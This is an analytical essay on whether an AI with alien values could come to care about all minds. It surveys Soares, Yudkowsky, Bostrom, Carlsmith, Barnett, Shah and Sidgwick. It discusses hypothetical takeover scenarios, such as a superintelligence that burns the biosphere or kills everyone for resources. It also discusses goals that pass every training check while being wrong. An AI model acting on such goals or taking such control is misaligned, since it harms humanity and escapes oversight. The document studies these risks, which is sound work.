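# Whether an AI with alien values could be cosmopolitan by its own lights

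## What the question asks

Cosmopolitan concern is care for other minds simply because they are minds, even if they are very different from one's own and can give nothing back. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether an AI would have this concern if nobody had chosen its goals. Some expect it to come with intelligence, while others think it came from human history in particular and expect a machine with a different history to lack it. A machine might also care about other minds in its own way, and it is unclear whether "cosmopolitan" would be the right word for that.

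The dispute affects how bad it would be for machines to replace people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems by reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone, since humans also succeeded earlier forms of life. Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to the New York Times, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quote both men in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer that they too care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors and share no human value. They object because they expect a superintelligence built with present methods to leave no room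 for such minds.

### From citizens of the world to machines

The word "cosmopolitan" comes from the Greek *kosmopolitēs*, "citizen of the world", which is what Diogenes the Cynic called himself in the fourth century BCE when asked where he came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) reads this mainly as a denial that he owed his native Sinope any special service. The Stoics added that a good person serves human beings as such, and will consider moving abroad to do it. They disagreed about who belonged to the cosmic city. Chrysippus, an early Stoic, included only those who lived in agreement with its law, while Roman Stoics included every human being because they held that all humans are rational.

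Most later versions of cosmopolitanism include only humans. According to the encyclopedia, all versions share the core idea that all human beings are, or can and should be, citizens of a single community. But the grounds that philosophers gave for membership often apply to more than humans. Kant's moral community includes all rational beings, and other thinkers based membership on the capacity for pleasure and pain. A rational machine, or an alien that can suffer, would already qualify on those grounds.

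Yudkowsky's *Cosmopolitan value*, last edited in 2017 on the reference site Arbital, applies the word "cosmopolitan" directly to aliens and AIs. It treats cosmopolitanism partly as a generalization from history. People have repeatedly met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, later come to care about them, and then judged that change to be moral progress. A cosmopolitan learns from this pattern and accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives, even if those lives are hard to understand. The actual history was less steady. Augustine reserved citizenship in the city of God for those who love God, centuries after the Roman Stoics had opened the cosmic city to everyone.

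Cosmopolitans respect value systems very different from their own, yet they recoil from most of the goals a superintelligence might have. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares address this apparent contradiction by arguing that many of those goals, if held by a sufficiently powerful agent, would prevent any other perspective from existing nearby. One can wish a being well without wanting it to have unchecked power over everyone else.

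### Goals, intelligence and alien values

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal and their children's happiness is a final one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used this distinction to state what he called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

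Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and much of his argument depends on that narrow definition. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis requires. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, an agent might plan very well while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. He also allows for exceptions at the margins. A very simple system may have no room for complex goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

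Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many, and the planning would be much the same for an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

That agent is the paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example. As Yudkowsky defines it in *Paperclip maximizer*, it always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In the more exact version, its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts. It seeks matter and energy and does whatever science helps it make paperclips. It doesn't change its goal, because it expects that it would make fewer paperclips with a different one. It isn't hostile to anyone, but other minds matter to it only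 as help, obstacles or raw material, so it has no cosmopolitan concern.

Alien values are final goals that nobody copied from human goals and that need not resemble them. A paperclip maximizer's goal is an extreme case. Bostrom argues that an AI's values could be further from ours than an extraterrestrial's, since any evolved creature would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, and a social one might even resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. It is less clear how far this describes systems that learn from human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says it is quite plausible that current training methods produce strange, inhuman drives. But he notes that human conduct also comes from a tangle of heuristics, so an odd mechanism inside a machine does not make its motives alien.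 He instead considers how far the whole system's behaviour departs from a human-like alternative, which makes alienness a matter of degree.

Extrapolated volition is what a person or species would want if it knew more, thought longer and were closer to what it wished to be. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A even though his volition is for box B, so giving him box A does not really help him. In another case, Fred decides to kill Steve and sincerely believes he is protecting other people, but he actually hates Steve and would be horrified at the plan once the hatred had faded. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. He also proposes a rough measure of "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the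 extrapolated wish to the person as they are today.

Yudkowsky also reaches cosmopolitanism through extrapolation. Humans who at first saw nothing to value in an alien civilization might come to value it once they understood it. Likewise, an AI's own standards could mean the standards it has now or those it would reach after long reflection. The paperclip maximizer's standards would be the same either way, since further knowledge improves only its methods. The standards of a mind with many conflicting drives could change a great deal.

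### Three readings of "cosmopolitan by its own lights"

To judge something by an agent's own lights is to judge it by that agent's standards, not those of people or of the minds the agent affects. "Cosmopolitan by its own lights" can mean at least three things.

On the self-description reading, an AI is cosmopolitan by its own lights if it sincerely calls itself so. On the human-concept reading, the AI follows its own standards, but its values must fit the concept that people express with the word, although what it does for other minds may look very strange. On the role reading, its values must play the part in its life that cosmopolitanism plays in human lives, whatever those values are about. Part of that role is to correct narrower loyalties. Many past cosmopolitans held racist or misogynist views, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that critics can use the ideal of world citizenship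 itself to expose those views as failures.

An AI might have the final goal that crystals grow undisturbed. At first it protects only the crystals in its own laboratory. After reflection, it decides this is narrow-minded, extends its protection to crystals everywhere, including kinds it had dismissed as ugly, and gives up other projects for their sake. It has read the word "cosmopolitan" in human books and applies it to itself. This AI counts as cosmopolitan on the self-description reading and, with some generosity, on the role reading. It does not count on the human-concept reading, because crystals are not minds and it would clear a city of people to protect them.

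Another possible AI sets aside part of its energy so that all the minds it meets can finish what they have begun, whether a symphony or a burrow. It wants nothing in return, has never described itself in moral terms, and has no narrower loyalty for the practice to correct. It does not count as cosmopolitan on the self-description reading, and probably not on the role reading. Many people would still say it cares about others in an odd way. Whether they would be right depends on how strange a case the human concept of caring can cover, which is a question for theories of meaning.

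### Four dimensions of concern

Agents that care about others can differ in whom they care about, how much they give, what they think is good for those they help, and whether they expect something in return.

Scope is the range of beings that an agent counts as minds that matter. In *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), the philosopher Jeff Sebo mentions two candidates, duties to all rational beings and duties to all sentient beings, and concludes that people should extend at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AIs. An AI could draw the line somewhere no human would. It might also count a being's welfare without giving that being's wishes any say. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a proposal of this kind, in which a superintelligence would extrapolate the wishes of living humans only, and animals would be protected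 to the extent that those extrapolated wishes favored it. One reason the article gives for leaving out all other sapient life is that much of it might have extrapolated wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

Weight is the share of its resources an agent devotes to the beings within its scope, as opposed to its other goals. Sebo (2025), in *The Moral Circle*, likewise asks both which non-humans matter and how much. Strict human cosmopolitans hold that the duty to help people in need is no stronger when they are compatriots, while moderate ones accept special duties to compatriots as well. Strict cosmopolitans therefore come close to impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. An agent can fall far short of impartiality and still have some cosmopolitan concern. For a superintelligence, writers discuss weights as small as a millionth or a billionth of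 the universe's resources, which would still be an enormous amount of matter and energy.

Scope and weight also interact. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that counts nearly all life forms equally as people and so builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. This AI would be more impartial than almost any human, but humans would get very little from it.

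Every helper needs a standard of benefit, a way to decide what is good for the recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* observes that altruistic acts rest on the helper's assumptions about well-being, which can be wrong even when the motive is admirable. They can also conflict with the recipient's beliefs. Someone who eases a Stoic's pain acts altruistically even though the Stoic denies that pain is bad. Humans share so much that such disagreements between them are usually limited. Yudkowsky and Soares list some ways an AI's standard might differ more from ours. It could grant every human wish within some energy budget, with no safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could hold people forever to the morals of the 2020s, or let them change but steer the change towards its own tastes. Any of these AIs would spend resources on people and believe it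 was giving them what they want.

Independence from any return is the degree to which concern would survive if the other party could neither repay nor retaliate. It depends mostly on whether helping is a final or an instrumental goal, since an agent that helps only as a means has a reason to stop when helping no longer serves its ends. A driver who slows down near a playground may both care about the children and fear punishment, and the encyclopedia counts her caution as altruistic so long as the care is among her motives. Independence does not require sacrifice. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket can give it away from wholly altruistic motives and lose nothing, so his act shows very little about how much weight he gives to other people's interests. An agent can also adopt a final goal for instrumental reasons. Bostrom describes agents that make honouring their commitments a final goal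 because partners will then trust them. After the change, such an agent keeps its word even when it no longer benefits from doing so.

An AI could want nothing in return from other minds and still not care about them for their own sake. The encyclopedia imagines a student of literature who wants James Joyce's *Ulysses* always to have readers who love and understand it, purely because the novel deserves them. The student wants nothing in return from these readers, but is devoted to the book rather than to them. An AI might similarly keep people alive as an audience for something it prized.

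### How likely, and what would count

The literature mixes a dispute about how likely a mind with alien values is to have cosmopolitan concern with one about what such a mind would have to be like to count as cosmopolitan. People can agree on every fact about an AI that helps others finish what they have begun and still disagree about whether to call it cosmopolitan. Agreeing on a definition would also leave open how often training would produce a mind that meets it. Yudkowsky says his disagreement with those who would let AIs find their own path is about likelihood. He maintains that both sides would be horrified by what a paperclip maximizer did with the universe and differ only in what they predict.

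The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and it allows for both a brilliant mind with no interest in others and one devoted to them. Predicting which will come about takes further evidence, and Bostrom names three sources. The most direct is the competence of the designers, but that tells us little about an AI whose goals people never chose. The second is inheritance from a human template, by which Bostrom means a copied human brain. Training on human text is a looser kind of inheritance, but Carlsmith thinks it may well shape an AI's motives, since such a system acquires concepts like honesty and helpfulness early in its development. The third is the instrumental goals that nearly any agent would have reason to pursue. These might lead an AI to treat others well while it needs them, but that is not the same as caring about them for their own sake.

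How likely an AI is to be cosmopolitan also depends on how the term is defined. It is far more demanding to require that an AI care about every sentient being, weigh them all equally and serve each by that being's own standard than to require a slight, lasting preference that some other minds do well. Soares (2023) argues that *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, which is a claim about likelihood, and its strength depends on which definition an AI is supposed to meet.

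## The argument that concern for all minds is a human value

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Nate Soares counts it as a win if artificial and alien beings fill the universe with kinds of fun he could barely understand, but he expects AI to leave the universe bleak. He thinks the wish for all minds to flourish is a human one, and that a machine will lack it unless something puts it there.

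He illustrates this with a story of first contact. Spacefaring humans meet drones that serve an Ant Queen and greet them as brethren. The drones reply that they would like to kill the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful for that, so they offer to trade instead. The humans ask whether it isn't in the nature of sentient life to respect other sentient life. "No", the drones reply, "that's a you thing". These humans grew up on books like *Ender's Game*, in which aliens kill people without realizing that individual humans are sentient, and are horrified when they find out. Learning that fact mattered to those aliens, but telling the Ant Queen that humans are sentient would change nothing, even though she is sentient herself.

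Soares says that the essay states his position without spending much time arguing for it. More of the reasoning is in a longer essay he published in 2022, where he answers the objection that it is hardly cosmopolitan to favour human values over those of an alien species. Taken together, the two essays contain roughly this argument:

1. Cosmopolitan concern is something that particular minds have. Many humans have it, at least on reflection.
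2. No value system is written into the universe itself, so a mind has this concern only if something in its makeup or history gave it the concern.
3. A mind can understand the concern, and even benefit from it, without coming to share it.
4. So intelligence alone does not supply cosmopolitan concern.
5. Minds can want an enormous range of things, and cosmopolitan wants occupy a narrow part of that range.
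6. The methods that developers now use to build AI do not aim reliably at that part.
7. So an AI built with those methods will probably not be cosmopolitan.

Someone could accept everything up to the claim about intelligence and still reject the final forecast, which depends on how wide the range of possible goals is and how well training selects goals from that range.

### Values that are ours without being about us

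A human value need not be selfish, though the label can make it sound that way. Soares prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and alien minds to get whatever satisfies aliens. That second desire is also his, even though it is about others. He suspects that when he asks for AI with human values, many critics think he is asking for machines that like vanilla. In the 2022 essay he compares a human who rejects speciesism to a citizen who rejects nationalism, whose citizenship does not make that view less sincere.

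One reader of the later essay doubted that the inclusive desire is a different kind of thing from the taste for vanilla, since it might just be a few steps more abstract. Soares could concede this without weakening his argument much, because he already treats both as facts about his own mind.

Soares also denies that any utility function, or rule for scoring outcomes, exists independently of every point of view. If explorers found sand on some planet that happened to spell out a utility function in Morse code, they would have no reason to adopt it unless their existing values told them to follow instructions found in sand. Soares thinks the same would hold if the function were written in the heavens. He argues that people who call their present values flawed must be comparing them with some standard that their own brains already point to. Philosophers who think that reason itself leads to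 impartial concern reject this step.

Such claims about minds in general are hard for humans to make. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises the possibility that the concepts people use to reason about radically different minds are too human for the task. That doubt applies equally to predictions that an alien would be kind and to confident predictions that it would feel nothing.

Soares takes cosmopolitanism to be a particular value, so he doesn't think it requires indifference between outcomes or an average of everybody's goals. In one of his examples, ant-people are preparing to annihilate the Fuzzies, a small species that has not yet reached technological maturity and lives in a region the ant-people control. A good cosmopolitan cares about both species and would rather buy the Fuzzies' safety than go to war for it, because war wastes resources. But the cosmopolitan should not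 give up some compassion for the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people.

The Blight has overrun a stretch of the universe. It looks vaguely alive from a distance but clearly isn't sentient. Soares thinks cosmopolitans might keep some of it in museums and clean up the rest. They can admire alien ways of life without pretending that all arrangements of matter are equally good.

Another of Soares's examples shows how much his idea of cosmopolitanism depends on human taste. If humans ended up with three times as much of the universe as their alien neighbours, he thinks they probably shouldn't give away a third of their stars to make the shares equal. He believes humans value fairness a great deal, but he expects most of the cosmopolitan value in a mixed world to come from the human side and from contact between the two. An ant philosopher with equally broad sympathies might reason the same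 way and favour the ants. An AI could therefore care about all minds and still not be cosmopolitan in Soares's sense, because it weighed human kinds of fun differently.

### From "ours" to "only ours"

The fact that a value is located in human brains does not show that other minds lack it. Hunger is also located in brains, and very different kinds of animals have it. People's knowledge that seven is prime is in their heads, but we would expect an alien mathematician to know it too. Soares does not make this mistake, and writes that it would be excellent news if cosmopolitanism turned out to be an alien value too.

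In 2022 he tentatively guessed that many aliens would be grudging trade partners who would kill humans if humans were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly. He also suspected that more aliens would be something like brethren than squiggle maximizers, his preferred name for agents like the paperclip maximizer. He had far less hope for AI. He thought human and alien values could plausibly overlap a lot, because similar evolutionary processes might have shaped both, but he did not find that much overlap plausible between humans and a misaligned AI. These claims about likelihood rest on his picture of how kindness evolved in humans, and the point about where human values are located does not support them.

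The story about the sand is about location, and it would be just as true if every AI ever built turned out to be kind. The Fuzzies and the Blight concern content, or what cosmopolitanism asks of those who hold it. Soares makes a claim about likelihood when he says that humanity isn't on track to build AIs that care about sentient beings everywhere. The claims about location are a good answer to someone who expects a machine to become cosmopolitan just by becoming smart, but not to someone who expects it to pick up the concern in some specific way, such as by learning from human writing. The Ant Queen example has the same limit. It shows that a clever and unmoved mind is conceivable, but a writer could as easily have invented a queen who was touched by the humans' greeting.

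The difference between understanding a value and holding it matters more when an AI learns from human writing. A language model can learn in detail what cosmopolitans want, and how they argue for it, without wanting any of it, much as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. But understanding may still make concern for all minds easier to acquire, since training can build on a concept the model already has. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, accepts that an AI could pick up human concepts while lacking human preferences. He still expects the concepts of value in its training data to play a large part in forming the preferences it does develop.

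The same gap is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to persuade AIs by writing to them. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* proposes a founding document for superintelligent AI that would not be based purely on human interests. It lists "naive cosmopolitanism" among the risks, because expressing species-neutral ideals does not ensure that an AI will adopt them. The author also asks why the document should have any influence when it makes up a tiny share of everything a model learns from. On this view, Soares is right about the gap, and we still need to find out what would close it.

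### The fragility of cosmopolitan value

Arbital's article on cosmopolitan value argues against expecting many different minds to want something close enough to "all minds to flourish", even though that goal sounds simple. Under the name "Fragility of Cosmopolitan Value", Yudkowsky claims there that if agents with random utility functions controlled the matter and energy that Earth's descendants could reach, they would not achieve even a tiny fraction of the possible value, even as judged by someone who understood exactly what they were doing and tried to take a very embracing view of it. Soares says similarly that "cosmopolitan value" refers to something very complex that has many separate requirements for the future, and that a random intelligent species is unlikely to want exactly that.

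The claim extends Yudkowsky's older argument about human values in general. If a future civilization kept every human value except boredom, it might replay one ideal experience forever. If it dropped the wish for contact with reality, it might put everyone in pleasant simulations. If it stopped caring about consciousness, it might fill the galaxies with busy systems that felt nothing. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for a formal argument behind these examples, and the closest he finds is an idea called extremal Goodhart.

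Let U be the true measure of value and V a slightly wrong one. Among the options people ordinarily face, those that score well on V tend to score well on U. A superintelligence chooses from a vastly larger set and picks the option x with the highest V. If the correlation does not hold in that larger set, a very high V(x) carries no information about U(x). The expected value of U(x) is then the average of U over the whole set, which is the value of a random arrangement of matter, and most people would place that near zero.

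The argument depends on whether and where the correlation breaks down, and Carlsmith notes that it needs much more detail on both. He also relays an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Removing consciousness from a written list of values changes little on the list but would change the world enormously. That example doesn't show that a mind with slightly different views on, say, the right balance of novelty and comfort would produce a worthless universe.

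Soares warns against a different hope, that complex goals will be good enough. In a second parable, AI engineers reassure each other that their system's goals won't be simple, just before it becomes superintelligent and burns the biosphere for fuel. It then fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped puppets dance to satisfy some drive left over from training. The puppets never repeat an utterance, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. But nobody is watching, and the AI took itself apart long ago because that was the efficient way to make more shows. The parable is an effective reply to anyone who values complexity for its own sake, but it offers no evidence that training will produce such drives.

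The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats this parable in 2025 with titanium cubes in place of squiggles. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds do not endorse cosmopolitanism, so even people who love diversity must refuse such minds unchecked power. They call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance. They allow that a mature civilization might someday create minds with no interest in variety or sentience, and that with guardrails those minds might even add something to it. They also argue that humanity could delay building superintelligence until it understands far more about how to do it well, so permanent human supremacy is not the only alternative.

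How far a claim about "most possible minds" applies to AI systems depends on how developers produce them. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet language models nearly always produce readable sentences, because training searches for them. Yudkowsky, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, answers that when a system has a false belief, reality contradicts its predictions. But a system with the wrong goals may behave well in every case its trainers check, and then nothing corrects it. Many different sets of goals could pass the same tests. This is a reason to distrust good behaviour as proof of good values, but it doesn't establish what share of the goals that pass would be cosmopolitan.

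### Not free, but perhaps cheap

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that an AI probably would not get cosmopolitan values automatically, but that it was hard to rule out a fairly wide range of possibilities for how easy they might be to get. He also complained that, with so little context, the essay seemed to set up weak opponents. Soares answered that he was not using the modest claim, that these values do not come automatically, to defend a stronger one about how hard they are to get. He had written the essay because people kept asking him why AI should have human values at all, and he wanted them to know that he shared their broader sympathies.

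Most of the disagreement is nonetheless about how much deliberate effort it would take to give an AI cosmopolitan values. One commenter suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved among many other agents, where helping others paid off. If so, it might be enough to train AIs in environments that reward cooperation and let the habit become a final goal. That would take little extra effort, since developers might train AIs that way for commercial reasons anyway. At the other extreme, developers might need a precise theory of how goals form inside a trained system, which nobody has. Showing that the values don't arise by default rules out only the possibility that no effort is needed. Soares says that we are not on track, but neither essay estimates how much effort would be enough.

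Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who has argued with Soares about how much kindness to expect from AI, also accepts the literal claim. He calls it an important step in explaining why handing over the universe to AI would be a weighty decision. But he disputes the suggestion that an AI would care so little about weak beings that it would kill everyone for their atoms. To do that, an AI would have to have extremely little kindness, not just lack broad cosmopolitanism.

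### Descendants and successors

Some of the people Soares seems to have in mind are much less worried about strange successors. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson urges people to free their artificial descendants to adapt to new worlds and choose what they will become. His main point, in a passage quoted in On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), is that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants" rather than competing aliens. Natural selection gives creatures instincts to favour their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson thinks fighting AIs for being strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

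*On Memetics* finds a basic confusion in the passage. The passage does have a difficulty, because selection among genes favours helping those who carry copies of one's genes, and AIs inherit culture from people rather than genes. Even if selection did favour helping AIs, that would be a fact about human instincts, and it would leave open whether the AIs cared about anyone in return.

When critics ask Hanson whether he would mind if future agents covered the universe in paperclips, he generally answers that AI values won't be that alien. He expects designers and markets to shape AIs to fit social roles made for humans, and laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for this prediction. But if it is right, AIs might acquire something like human concern for others from the jobs they do, which is the kind of easy route that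 Ngo leaves open.

Hanson also thinks the worry is much older than AI. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes Hanson as treating fears of AI doom as part of a broader fear of the future and of changing values. With or without AI, human descendants will probably end up with values that would shock people today. Someone who objects to AI successors because their values would be strange may therefore have to object to distant human descendants as well.

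Richard Sutton's argument appeals to humanity's own predecessors. In the remarks that the book's supplement quotes, he calls it arrogant to think that our form should be the one that lasts forever, but he doesn't predict that AIs would care about other minds. A person could agree that humans have no claim to permanence and still think it would be terrible for a machine to kill everyone and fill space with paperclips.

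Christiano thinks that Soares misdescribes both men, and that they would tell Soares he doesn't understand their position if he showed them his essay. He adds that Hanson seems not to understand Soares either. He thinks a closer summary of their position is that humans and AIs will probably want different things, and that from a human point of view it would be better if human wishes shaped the universe. But people shouldn't make huge sacrifices to secure this, and shouldn't keep AIs doing their bidding forever in a slave society, since people would not want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. People today also benefit from their ancestors' openness to change, even if those ancestors had little choice. On this view, imagining endless paperclips weakens the intuition that we should respect the AIs we build only because it involves the unrealistic assumption that what AIs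 make will be sterile.

This version of the argument starts from human concern for other minds and is about what that concern obliges people to do for the minds they create. It does not require machines to become cosmopolitan automatically. The two sides disagree about whether an AI's future would be sterile, and also about how much control a cosmopolitan may keep over another mind's future. No prediction would settle the second disagreement, so Yudkowsky's diagnosis that the two sides share the same values and differ only in their predictions is too simple.

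Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, tests how far these sympathies go by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably have their own hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans, whose position he compares to that of Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out. He appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace people by force. He also hopes they would have traits such as consciousness, individuality and some interest in art or philosophy, but doubts that such AIs will appear by default. His standard is less demanding than Soares's, because an AI that left people alone and lived an interesting life could meet it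 without caring what happens to every mind in the universe.

### Barnett on how contingent the concern is

Barnett takes a utilitarian approach, considering the total amount of satisfaction and giving no special weight to human preferences. By that measure, he thinks it is unclear whether a future run by unaligned AIs would be worse than one run by humans. One of his reasons does not depend on AIs being kind. A conscious AI that enjoyed making paperclips would get satisfaction from them, much as some people get satisfaction from luxury watches, and a utilitarian has no obvious reason to count one and ignore the other. A universe of contented paperclip makers could thus contain a great deal of value without any cosmopolitan concern. Soares's argument that AIs won't share our concern for all minds does not by itself show that the future they made would be worthless. He also needs the claim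 that nobody would be there to enjoy it, which he does expect to be true.

Barnett also doubts that humans are unusually utilitarian. Few people are total utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a wild habitat than rearrange it for the benefit of the animals living there. Since humans have only modest utilitarian concern, he argues, other intelligent beings might easily match or exceed it. Similarly, humans aren't very obsessed with building pyramids, so there is little reason to think that aliens would be less so. He argues that it is highly uncertain how contingent utilitarian concern is, and that this should make people less confident that AI futures would be worthless, though he does not claim to know that AIs will be good utilitarians.

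Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered with a toy model. He supposes that there are a million values a mind might have, given the moral concepts humans use. Humanity has a random thousand of them, including Shah's own, and weights them equally. An AI that faithfully copied humanity would then give Shah's value a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI has its own random selection of S values, also weighted equally. The chance that Shah's value is among them is S/1,000,000, and its weight would then be 1/S. The expected weight is S/1,000,000 × 1/S, or one in a million, however many values the AI has. To anyone who already holds one of humanity's values, a new random set therefore looks a thousand times worse than the present one.

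The model assumes, however, that an AI's values are independent of humanity's. If a tenth of the AI's weight fell on values drawn from the thousand human values and the rest on values drawn from the full million, the expected weight on Shah's value would rise to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the earlier figure. That is still well below the human figure, but the size of the loss now depends on what share of their values AIs inherit from the people who wrote their training data, and no one can work that out from the space of possible values.

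Barnett replied that Shah treats cosmopolitan and utilitarian values as much narrower and more fragile than Barnett does. If they are that fragile, he argued, future generations of humans are unlikely to keep them either, and he noted that utilitarianism did not really exist as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago. Shah answered that future humans would still have much more in common with him than an AI would. People feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which he thinks helps explain why some become utilitarians. He is less sure that AIs will have such feelings, because in current training the learning and the thinking happen separately and the system never perceives its own reward. Barnett thinks it quite likely that sophisticated AIs will be conscious. Neither has evidence that would settle how often concern for all minds arises without a human body and upbringing, so the question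 remains about as open as Barnett says it is.

### Whether humans would be alien to one another

Carlsmith worries that the argument for the fragility of value proves too much. If small differences in values lead to worthless futures under extreme optimization, he asks how many humans' values would lead to such futures, as well as those of AIs. Some of his friends would be happy with the repetitive bliss or the experience machines that Yudkowsky regards as ruined futures. If they still felt that way after long reflection, they would in effect be paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

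Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering. The two groups have similar styles of thinking and even read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Selfish people are even less aligned with one another, since each wants good things for themselves. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would leave each person trusting only their present self, since even a book or indigestion might change them. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky, but he thinks several of Yudkowsky's premises push toward it.

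The usual reply is that humans share bodies, genes, brain structure and much of their upbringing, so their values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong, convenient and so far undefended empirical hypothesis. He adds that Soares's reason for distrusting AI reflection seems to apply to people too. Soares expects the first AI minds to be tangles of drives whose final goals depend on the details of how they resolve their inner conflicts, and human minds also look like that.

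A safer reply is that fragility comes in degrees. Soares's vague intuition in 2022 was that a future shaped by humanity's extrapolated volition would be best, followed by one left to humans without superintelligent help, then one shaped by a random alien species, and finally one shaped by a misaligned AI, with a large drop at each step. On such a scale, a future shaped by one person's values could be much worse by another's standards without being worthless. Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many humans would create far better futures than one full of paperclips. But this reply gives up the idea that any small error ruins the future, and it means that the distance between human and AI values has to be measured. If the differences between people turn out to be tolerable even under heavy optimization, that would be some evidence that an AI trained on human culture need not match human values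 exactly either.

Carlsmith also suggests that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent takes over everything and then optimizes as hard as it can. People have never shared one utility function, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions keep any one of them from becoming a dictator. He doesn't think having many AIs would be enough to solve the problem. A world of competing staple maximizers and thumbtack maximizers could be as empty as one full of paperclips, and beings that care about others would still need enough power to protect themselves.

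A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected to the related idea that every new powerful agent with different values makes things worse for those already here. If that were true, population growth would be bad for everyone alive, because each newcomer has different aims and takes a share of the power. The reader doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better for its inhabitants than one of eight billion, and saw no reason to think differently about AIs of roughly human ability. The comparison could fail if the AIs were warlike, stayed outside human culture or formed a natural coalition against people. It fits AIs that have to live among equals much better than it fits the single superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which would be restrained only by its own values.

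## Arguments that reason alone leads to impartial concern

Several philosophers have argued that any mind that reasons well enough must come to care about others impartially, whatever it originally wanted. These arguments would apply even to a superintelligence with no rivals, since it could still reason about what it ought to do. If one of them works, the Ant Queen in Soares's story is making a mistake that a sufficiently clever queen would eventually find.

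These arguments are usually aimed at a human egoist, someone who puts their own happiness before everybody else's. A paperclip maximizer has no special regard for itself. It would melt itself down if that led to more paperclips, and it has no preference about which agent makes them. An argument could therefore refute egoism without applying to the maximizer.

### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

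The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, looked for moral principles as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic. The ones he found lead to impartial concern in roughly these steps:

1. If an action is right for one person, it is right for anyone similar in similar circumstances. The bare fact that they are two different people makes no difference.
2. A person's good on the whole is made up of the goods of the separate moments of their life, and a moment doesn't count for less merely because it comes later.
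3. In the same way, universal good is made up of the goods of all individuals.
4. From the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's, unless more good is likely to result in one case than in the other.
5. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, and not just at some part of it.
6. So each person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or to bring about.

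This leaves room for ordinary life, because Sidgwick thinks most people do the most good by concentrating on a few others who are close to them. He also expects a "plain man" to agree without hesitation that it would not be right to pursue his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to anyone else. Plain men in Victorian England may have agreed, but that is weak evidence that an AI with alien values would.

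Sidgwick himself describes how an egoist could resist the argument. An egoist who says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, or that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, has made a claim about the universe, and Sidgwick can reply that his happiness is only one part of the good in it. But if the egoist says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, Sidgwick admits that nobody can prove to him that the difference between his happiness and another's is not all-important for him. Sidgwick adds in a note that sympathy might change such a person's mind, but argument can only show him that kindness often serves his own interests. He would then value the general happiness as a means to his own.

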